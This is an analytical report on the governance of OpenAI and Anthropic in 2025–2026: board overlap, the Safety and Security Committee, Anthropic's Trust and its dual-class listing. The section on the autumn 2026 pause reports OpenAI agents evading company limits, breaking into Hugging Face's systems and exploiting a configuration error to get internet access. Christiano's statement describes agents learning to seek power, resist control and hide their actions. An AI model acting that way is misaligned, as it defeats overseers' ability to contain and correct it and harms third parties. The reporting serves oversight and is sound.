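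The agreements also revived the OpenAI Charter, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safer rival and assist it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI committed to having the PBC use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. But the promise to assist a rival isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it doesn't bind the company the way the rule about safety decisions does.

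### Who can enforce the agreements

| Commitment | Who can act | How |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints and removes the PBC's directors | The nonprofit's board | By a vote |
| The PBC's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The nonprofit's board, the attorneys general and possibly large shareholders | By removing directors or going to court |
| The SSC can require safety measures and halt a release | The SSC, or the attorneys general if it neglects its duty | Through the SSC's contract with the PBC, or in court |
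| The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or weaker Class N rights | The attorneys general | By reviewing the change and, if necessary, going to court |
| Nonprofit directors are available to meet officials twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter | The attorneys general | By asking for a meeting or going to court |
| The nonprofit has two directors who don't sit on the PBC's board within a year, and the PBC publishes a report every year | The attorneys general | In court |

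California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide what OpenAI must do to remedy a breach. OpenAI can't withdraw from the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent.

Specific promises are easier to enforce than a charity's general duties. To prove that directors have neglected their mission, an attorney general has to challenge their judgment, which courts are reluctant to second-guess. But an official can show that OpenAI missed a deadline for appointing a director by checking the date and who is on the board.

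The notice period gives the attorneys general time to object to a change, but not the power to veto it. California can hire experts to study the change at the nonprofit's expense, and the 21 days don't begin until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts. Once the period ends, Bonta would have to persuade a judge to stop the transaction.

In Delaware, Kathy Jennings can also sue, and after the restructuring she said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

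Shareholders with at least 2% of the PBC's stock might also be able to enforce the rule about safety, but few investors would sue to make a company ignore their own returns. The nonprofit has the strongest reason to sue, and its 26% stake is more than enough. But most of its directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would be suing themselves. Members of the public have no right to enforce the agreements.

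### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, soon after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced they were leaving. Its members were four directors, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, and five senior technical staff (OpenAI, 2024). The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was helping to oversee the company he ran.

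In September 2024, after a 90-day review, the board made the SSC an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; Altman was no longer a member. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that the committee and the full board would oversee model launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns.

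The 2025 agreements made this arrangement harder to undo. The SSC has to remain part of the nonprofit, and its chair can't be a director of the PBC. The chair may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and must receive the same information as the directors. OpenAI has to tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority.

The SSC can also halt a release that OpenAI's own rules, set out in its Preparedness Framework, would allow. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous reaches the "High" level and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that could open new routes to severe harm reaches the "Critical" level and also needs safeguards during development.

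Under the framework, a group of staff assesses the model and its safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides whether to release the model, and the SSC may intervene. The California memorandum seems to describe a stronger power. It says a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC will give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, consistent with the committee's earlier practice.

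If every release needs the committee's approval, a model stays unreleased until the members are satisfied, but if the committee can only intervene, the model goes out unless busy, part-time directors notice a problem and act in time. OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said only that the committee "may" oversee the company's decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient.

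The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had resisted.

Kolter's testimony suggests that the committee reviews models before their release and doesn't approve them automatically. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Some of the delays may have happened before October 2025, since the committee had gained the power to delay releases a year earlier.

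### The same people on both boards

When OpenAI completed its restructuring, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the PBC's board. The others had to supervise the company as nonprofit directors while helping to run it as PBC directors.

If the nonprofit's board investigated whether the PBC's directors had ignored a safety problem, most of its members would be judging themselves, and if it voted on replacing those directors, they would be voting on their own dismissal. Not For Private Gain argued that the power to appoint and dismiss directors would become "effectively meaningless" if the people on both boards were loyal mainly to the PBC. That power would then mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

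Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. His claim was too sweeping even then, since the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman in 2023, though it couldn't make the dismissal last.

Legally, the overlap between the boards matters less for safety decisions than for others. A director who sits on both must consider only the mission on a safety question, whichever board is meeting. The duties differ when the PBC's board discusses prices, pay or a stock market listing. In practice, though, a director who spends most of a meeting on revenue may find it hard to set that aside when the discussion turns to safety. An advantage of the overlap is that directors who sit on both boards know what the company is planning.

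To manage the problem, the agreements require the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers to train the directors in their duties every year. They also require most of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they aren't employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. But the PBC's board decides who meets this standard.

In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a financial company that is a prominent customer of OpenAI. Evidence from Musk's lawsuit also drew attention to directors' investments. OpenAI had signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo owned shares. Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, an energy company negotiating to supply OpenAI with power.

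Experienced investors and executives often have interests in many technology companies, and a business relationship doesn't prove that a decision was corrupt. Still, such relationships make the overlap more worrying. A nonprofit board with no stake in these deals could examine them with some detachment, but few of OpenAI's directors are in that position.

### Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board

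On September 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would join the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He would also be an observer on the PBC's board, able to attend its meetings but not vote. He became the second director, after Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the technique of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. When he joined OpenAI's board, he was a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will take no part in government work on OpenAI or in any of the center's model evaluations. A drawback of the appointment is therefore that it takes one of the government's most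 experienced specialists away from testing any company's models.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of people permanently losing control of AI in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but warned that these estimates were subjective and did not come from a precise model.

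He was concerned for two main reasons. First, AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He thought this feedback might produce a decade's worth of algorithmic progress within six months, though he was very unsure when it would start. Second, companies train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. An agent trained this way might learn to seek power, resist human control and hide what it has done if doing so earned it more reward.

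Christiano didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it considerably if it "rises to the occasion" by improving its safeguards, slowing down when necessary and sharing evidence about risks. He said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and asked people to judge every AI company by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

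The appointment also met a requirement of the agreements about seven weeks early. The nonprofit had until late October 2026 to find a second director who didn't sit on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, said the timing looked like "a PR move" because it came during an uproar over safety at the company. OpenAI said its governance was stronger with people prepared to "challenge prevailing assumptions".

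The timing is poor evidence for either view, because OpenAI had to appoint someone that autumn anyway. Its choice of Christiano is better evidence, because it could have met the requirement with another banker. Christiano has publicly said that the company isn't on track to make its technology acceptably safe, and he would embarrass it badly by resigning in protest. Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for a new director with expertise in safety, which he clearly has.

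His formal power is modest. The nonprofit's board has 11 members, and nine of them also sit on the PBC's board. His vote probably counts for more on the SSC, which had only four members when it became independent in 2024. He can't vote on the PBC's budget, its executives' pay or its plans for a stock market listing, all of which affect the pressure to release a model.

### The pause of autumn 2026

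During 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly evaded the limits the company had set for them. In the most serious case, in July, they broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by halting some training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a two-week pause.

OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most advanced models by trial and reward, and stopped running them internally. It then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the agents' findings included previously unknown flaws in open-source software and ways for isolated agents to communicate. OpenAI fixed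 the weaknesses, cut off live internet access during training and resumed on October 1.

In late September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told NPR that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI was concerned about unauthorised behaviour.

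The SSC's role in either decision, if it had one, is not publicly known. NPR attributed the delay of Astra to concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Neither Boston 25 News' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* nor The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) mentions the committee in its account of the September pause. Christiano had joined the SSC 11 days before the pause began, but there is no public evidence that he or the committee asked for it. OpenAI has said the SSC would oversee its investigation of the July incident.

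If OpenAI's executives decided on the pause themselves, the pause shows that they were willing to stop but doesn't test the agreements. The committee's power matters most when executives want to go ahead and the committee disagrees. Executives may have been more cautious because they knew the committee could overrule them, but an outsider can't distinguish that from ordinary prudence.

The pause also raised the question of whether the committee can stop a training run. The memorandum lets the SSC oversee both the development and release of OpenAI's models and require safety measures "up to and including" halting a release. The committee could reasonably treat a pause in training as one of those measures. But OpenAI could argue that halting a release is the strongest measure the memorandum allows, so the committee can't stop a training run. The July and September incidents both involved models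 that OpenAI was still training or testing, so a power that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent them.

### Not For Private Gain's update

In September 2026, shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) published a review of all 20 commitments. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of the legal group LASST wrote it with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of the advocacy group Encode.

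| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit keeps its power over directors, and the SSC has delayed models |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general, notice of major changes, training for directors |
| Partly compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety, resources for the nonprofit, an independent majority on the PBC's board |
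| Uncertain | 1 | Committees made up only of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director, and the first annual report |

The paper didn't find that OpenAI had definitely broken any commitment. It presumed OpenAI was keeping eight of them, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. Unlike the public, the attorneys general can ask for the missing information at their regular meetings.

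The most serious doubt in the review was whether OpenAI had put the mission first in its safety decisions. Before the July attack, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company's systems for monitoring models' reasoning didn't run during the test. These were bad failures, but they don't prove a breach, because the rule forbids the PBC's directors to consider shareholders' interests, and it isn't clear that any director knew about the warning signs. If none did, the problem was that the information didn't reach them, and the relevant commitment would be the SSC's right to information.

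The complaint about resources is stronger. The paper found no evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired grantmaking staff. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

The nonprofit could fix this itself. The memorandum requires the PBC to provide the staff that the nonprofit reasonably requests, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision about what it needs. If the SSC has no staff of its own, either the nonprofit's board hasn't asked for any or the PBC isn't complying with the memorandum. The first seems more likely, because nearly all of the nonprofit directors who would make the request also sit on the PBC board that would receive it.

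The paper also criticised OpenAI's safety rules. In May 2026 the company published a second set, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code of practice. The fines under SB 53 apply to this document, which promises less than the older Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level until it has adequate safeguards. The new document also includes little about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

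OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* answers part of this criticism by saying that the two frameworks together describe the company's practices and that OpenAI will keep using and developing the older one. Even if that is true, OpenAI is less likely to be fined for breaking a promise that appears only in the older framework.

The older framework was also out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but hadn't updated it since April 2025, so it didn't mention the committee's new place in the nonprofit. It also set no specific safeguards for models at the Critical level, because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model got there. When Astra reached that level in hacking ability, OpenAI had to improvise its precautions. The company said in August that it would update the framework.

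The review called on OpenAI to use its first annual report, due in the autumn, to explain how the SSC had used its authority and what it knew before the July attack. It also called for a promise that the nonprofit would keep its powers after a stock market listing, which OpenAI was reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

### The "OpenAI Report Card"

The *OpenAI Report Card* appeared in October 2026, around the first anniversary of the agreements. It was apparently written by EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups. The Report Card mentions a letter to Bonta from the same source, sent in May 2026, the month EyesOnOpenAI wrote to ask him to revisit the deal.

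The Report Card concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It acknowledged that Christiano's appointment satisfied the agreement but noted that nine of the 11 nonprofit directors still served on both boards. It argued that nobody could realistically have expected such a board to put the mission ahead of profit.

It was harsher about safety, saying that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams over roughly two years, including its Preparedness team just before the July attack, and had removed safety from its mission. Not For Private Gain, however, had found that the mission hadn't changed.

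The agreements and the Report Card may concern different texts. The agreements protect the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, while the Report Card refers to OpenAI's "mission-statement language". A company can change how it describes its mission without amending the certificate. Even so, if a charity stops mentioning safety when it describes its purpose, critics have reason to ask whether its priorities have changed.

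Dissolving a team isn't necessarily a breach either, because the agreements don't specify how OpenAI must organise its staff. But it makes the SSC's work harder, because part-time directors depend on safety researchers inside the company to tell them what to worry about.

### The replies from OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI has answered the criticism mainly by describing what it changed after July. In its November 2026 account of its safety practices, OpenAI said it now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including whenever staff use them with tools. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also said its new requirements were slowing releases. If it follows these rules, they fix some of the failures that Not For Private Gain described, but OpenAI set the rules itself and can change them.

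The Report Card says that after the July attack, OpenAI also urged California to add shutdown controls and independent audits to SB 53. Both had been in SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed in 2024.

Bonta defended the deal when he announced it, saying that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used its charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritized safety (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Jennings said that OpenAI had agreed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

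In May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to reopen the deal, citing evidence from Musk's lawsuit (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The memorandum gives him some grounds to do so. He agreed not to object provided that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate and left out nothing material, and he reserved all his rights. If the trial showed that OpenAI had hidden something important, he could argue that his promise no longer held. But reversing the restructuring after investors have put billions into the new company would be much harder than blocking it in advance.

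By September 2026, California was investigating the July attack. Fifteen other states, led by Iowa, had demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California and Delaware didn't join them, and neither is known to have sued OpenAI over the agreements.

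## 2026: Anthropic's trust gains a board majority and the company goes public

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors but don't serve on the board, whereas most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the company they supervise. In April 2026 the Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board for the first time. On November 19 Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq at $83 a share, and its seven co-founders received a new share that carries most of the votes on general shareholder business.

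### A majority, then a tie

Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the company's charter has let the Trust fill four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings already held two of those four seats. Chris Liddell, who had worked in Donald Trump's White House, took the third. Anthropic did not say who had elected him when it announced his appointment, but loops (2026) worked out by elimination that it must have been the Trust, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. On April 14 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave its appointees a majority on the board.

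The Trust lost its majority within six weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and by early October the Trust hadn't replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three elected by shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi).

If the Trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model that summer and the other three had wanted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The Trust's directors couldn't have acted alone, because Delaware's default quorum on a board of seven is four.

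The Trust's directors might, however, have won a vote to dismiss Amodei. He would have had no casting vote because of his obvious conflict of interest. If he had also stayed out of the meeting, Delaware's default rules would have let the Trust's directors dismiss him by three votes to two.

The Trust could have ended the deadlock at any time by filling its own vacancy, though finding a suitable director can take months. It had the right to appoint a majority of the board, but its appointees would not be a majority until someone took the seat.

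### The new trustees

The Trust was also replacing its own members. One new trustee was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the expert group that Gavin Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. In Anthropic's announcement, Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, said the trustees needed people who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. Cuéllar later left the Trust.

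Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined the trust in June 2026. In a statement Anthropic published, he said that how AI turns out will depend partly on the institutions people build around it. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, followed in October. They joined Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed for its listing, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Of the five original trustees, only Shah remained.

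Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the SEC before the listing, describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees cover the last three fields well, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Bernanke ran an institution that had to make unpopular decisions quickly and with poor information, experience that most safety researchers lack. Stubbs should be able to follow a technical argument about a model's risks, but the trustees would still depend on other people to tell them which risks to ask about.

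Trustees can renew their one-year terms without limit, and they must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint anyone. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a job was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought might help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

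### Five classes of shares

Anthropic divided its stock into five classes for the listing. Two of the classes have only one share each, and three give their holders no claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total while Class F exists | Yes | No end date |
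| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes the Trust's directors | No | No end date |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No | After fewer than three co-founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
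| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No | When Class F ends |

Class A stock gives buyers a share of Anthropic's profits but very little influence over the company. Anthropic warned them that they generally wouldn't be able to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

The largest outside investors have even fewer votes. After the listing, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic and Google about 13.4%, all or mostly in Class N stock. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought another $26 billion of Class N in a private sale at the same time as the public one. These investors can't gain votes by buying more Class N shares or by converting them while they still own them.

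However, the partners have other ways to pressure the company. Five of the seven buyers already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through others. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to help rent it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. The contracts for such deals set when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used its rights under these contracts to influence Anthropic's decisions.

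Anthropic has enough money that it doesn't need to give in to a supplier soon. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, and Zvi calculated from the registration statement that it had about $131 billion on hand in June. Its contracts required it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026. This eases a worry that Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute raised in 2024, that Anthropic might run short of money and have to accept a technology company's terms. But the company's total commitments came to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing. To pay for them, it must keep growing or raising money, and a supplier or lender would have much more leverage if growth stalled.

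### How the founders' vote works

The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder business, enough to decide it by themselves. One of their candidates for the board would win even if every Class A holder voted against that candidate. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' percentage of the vote.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported the plan before Anthropic made its filing public. Its sources said the extra votes would help protect the founders from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. In its filing, Anthropic called the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

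The seven are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. If the founders have no majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. For example, three founders might support a proposal while three opposed it and one abstained. If Class A holders supported it by 60% to 40%, the founders' share would split the same way and the proposal would pass.

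The founders also hold about 240 million Class A shares each, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but they will keep control. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in how to vote the Class F share.

The sunset rule ends the founders' control only after at least five of them have left, so the group directing their 50.1% of the vote may shrink before then. If three founders remained, two would be a majority and could direct all of it. Once only two remained, their control would end 90 days later.

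At that point Class A holders would control the general vote, but they couldn't change the board quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing, the directors would then serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, so only about a third would face election in any year. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers. The Trust would keep its seats, since the Class T share has no end date. Zvi therefore expects the Trust to run Anthropic eventually, but only well after the date when Anthropic expects AI to transform the world.

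### Three directors or four

Accounts differ on how many of the seven directors the Trust can appoint and remove. Stokel-Walker reported that it could do so for four. Others count three, because they say the Trust's choice for the fourth seat needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control.

The prospectus supports parts of both accounts. According to Zinner, who worked from the final version, the Trust elects four directors, but one of those seats requires additional approval. Zvi noticed the same complication in the October filing and called the seat "trickier" than the rest. Anthropic said on the cover of that filing that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect a majority.

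The Trust can therefore choose three directors freely but needs someone else's agreement on a fourth. The founders' share carries the right to fill the other three seats alone. Neither side can fill the Trust's fourth seat over the other's objection, because only the Trust can elect that director and it needs agreement to do so.

If the two sides couldn't agree, the seat might stay empty, and the board would again have three directors from each. If the chief executive could still break ties under the new charter, the founders would gain from a long disagreement and have little reason to compromise. If he couldn't, either side could block the other's proposals, and the executives would probably carry on as before.

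When Anthropic filed for its listing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointed by the Trust. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan has relevant experience. Anthropic said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company has to test a potentially dangerous product, decide when the evidence is good enough, and delay a profitable launch if it isn't.

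The committee's influence over a release is less clear than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is backed by an agreement with California's attorney general. Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's executives to leave the release of a powerful model to the board. The trustees can choose directors and give advice, but they have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to the filing cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

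Because one holder elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules, including the one that requires independent directors on the nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on that committee. A founder will therefore hear about new trustees before the Trust appoints them and have time to object, though she can't veto them.

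### Who can end the Trust

The Trust's board seats matter only while the Trust exists. Zach Stein-Perlman found 75% and 85% supermajorities in the 2024 certificate, but these may no longer apply because Anthropic has since rewritten the certificate more than once.

The post by loops described the version of the certificate in force in early October 2026. loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the Trust. They could convert the Class T stock into ordinary stock only with the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops therefore assumed that the power to dissolve the Trust was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit whom the Trust could appoint.

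Anthropic replaced that certificate too when it went public. Zvi, who read the registration statement closely, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The founders' votes are therefore probably decisive. Popular AI says the employees' Class E shares carry a vote on "specified protections", which fits Zvi's reading. Stokel-Walker found that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties.

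On this reading, outside investors can't end the Trust by themselves. All the Class A shares together have only 49.9% of the general vote, and the founders own some of those shares. Amazon and Google have no general vote. Outside investors could end the Trust alone only if they had a separate vote that excluded the founders, and Zvi's account doesn't suggest that they do.

The employees are an unusual choice for this role. According to Zvi, their Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes will therefore tend to be those who received a lot of stock and pledged much of it. They have less to gain personally from a higher share price than an ordinary investor with the same stake. They may also be people who joined early, work closely with the founders and trust them.

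Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023, and they also have a legal say in whether the Trust survives. If the Trust's directors tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, they would have to persuade the staff as well as the rest of the board.

### What a small shareholder can do

While Anthropic was private, shareholders had to own at least 2% of its stock to sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit. At the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected before the listing, a 2% stake would have cost about $30 billion.

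The $2 million threshold for a listed PBC equals about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach it, according to CNA's *Explainer-What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, so 241 people who each bought 100 shares for $8,300 could have qualified together. Two days after the listing was priced, the shares closed at $88.91, which lowered the number needed to about 22,500.

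A safety group could easily find that many supporters, but winning in court would be much harder. Courts would still defer to informed directors with no conflict of interest, so a director who had read a safety assessment and weighed it against the downsides of delay would probably win even if the decision turned out badly. Delaware judges have decided very few cases about PBCs, so neither side could be sure how a court would treat a decision about a dangerous model.

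A lawsuit might still be useful if a judge let it go far enough to bring out internal documents, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI did.

Investors who want more profit will have difficulty too. Anthropic warned them that the board might not resolve conflicts in their favour, and that its decisions might reduce the value of the shares. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a PBC doesn't have to obtain the highest reasonable price when it is up for sale. A buyer therefore couldn't force Anthropic's directors to sell just by offering the highest price.

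### Fried and Reiter's argument for a kill switch

Before the listing, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter argued in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) that investors should be able to get rid of the Trust. Their argument starts from a conflict they see in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company takes money from people who want a profit, then lets a self-appointed group of "guardians" decide how much profit to give up for the mission.

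Fried and Reiter argue that a guardian who goes too far can hurt the mission as well as the investors, because investors, customers and politicians will react. Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the brand an independent board that would choose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

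For two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board kept their disagreements private. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. The announcement led to counterboycotts, lawsuits and a campaign by activist investors (Fortune, 2026). Some US states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, and its chief executive resigned.

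Unilever could not legally dismiss the board, so it had a strong incentive to work around it. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors, whom nobody could remove either, made a similar mistake when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic has a better design because its shareholders can end the Trust by a supermajority vote and remove the directors it appointed. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026), they call this power a "kill switch". They expect it to work mainly as a threat, because trustees who know that shareholders can dismiss them will avoid "doing too much". A small intervention that shareholders tolerate may do more good than a dramatic one that leads them to end the Trust.

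The evidence for this is thin because, by Fried and Reiter's own count, only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have ever had guardians whom investors couldn't remove. Ben & Jerry's guardians also got along with Unilever for about twenty years before the crisis, longer than many ordinary boards and owners manage. If investors could have voted out OpenAI's directors, the directors might have prepared more carefully, or might not have acted at all.

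The kill switch discourages useful interventions as well as harmful ones. Anthropic created the Trust for rare cases in which safety is expensive, which is also when investors would be angriest. If a delay of several months cost shareholders $100 billion but prevented a catastrophe, the trustees would be right to support it. But that is also when they would most risk losing their positions, and they would have to act before anyone could prove that the danger was real.

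Ben & Jerry's is a poor comparison in this respect, because nobody thought that licensing ice cream sales might endanger the whole public. Fried and Reiter could reply that high stakes make it more important for guardians to keep shareholders' support. If the Trust provoked shareholders into abolishing it over one model, it couldn't object to later ones.

### Founder control or investor control

Fried and Reiter's argument, published in May 2026, assumed that investors would restrain the trustees, but the terms of the listing changed that. If Zvi is right that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, the trustees now have more reason to worry about offending the founders than about offending investors.

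These groups have somewhat different interests. After giving away 80% of their shares, the founders would still have about $4 billion each at the offer price, so they would lose a lot if the price fell. But they may care more than an investment fund does about Anthropic's purpose, its reputation among researchers and their own place in history, so they might take either side in a dispute about safety.

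The new terms strongly favor the founders if they want to be careful and investors want to go faster. Investors can't vote the founders off the board, elect a rival director or pass a resolution against the founders' wishes. They can only sell their shares, refuse to invest more or try suing. The Trust would probably support the founders, and its directors would give them a large board majority.

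The terms do much less if the founders want to release a model that the Trust thinks is dangerous. The Trust's directors could vote against the release if executives brought the decision to the board and the Trust had filled all four of its seats. If the directors won the vote, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. This is a real check on the founders, because the employees have their own votes and may share the trustees' concerns. But public shareholders couldn't help the Trust, because the founders can outvote them.

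Several critics worry mostly about this second possibility. Protos objected that the public had to trust that the founders were fit for their roles, since no shareholder vote could remove them. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing the MisAnthropic Statement. According to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the signatories accused the company of racing to be the first to build AI able to improve itself, while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control.

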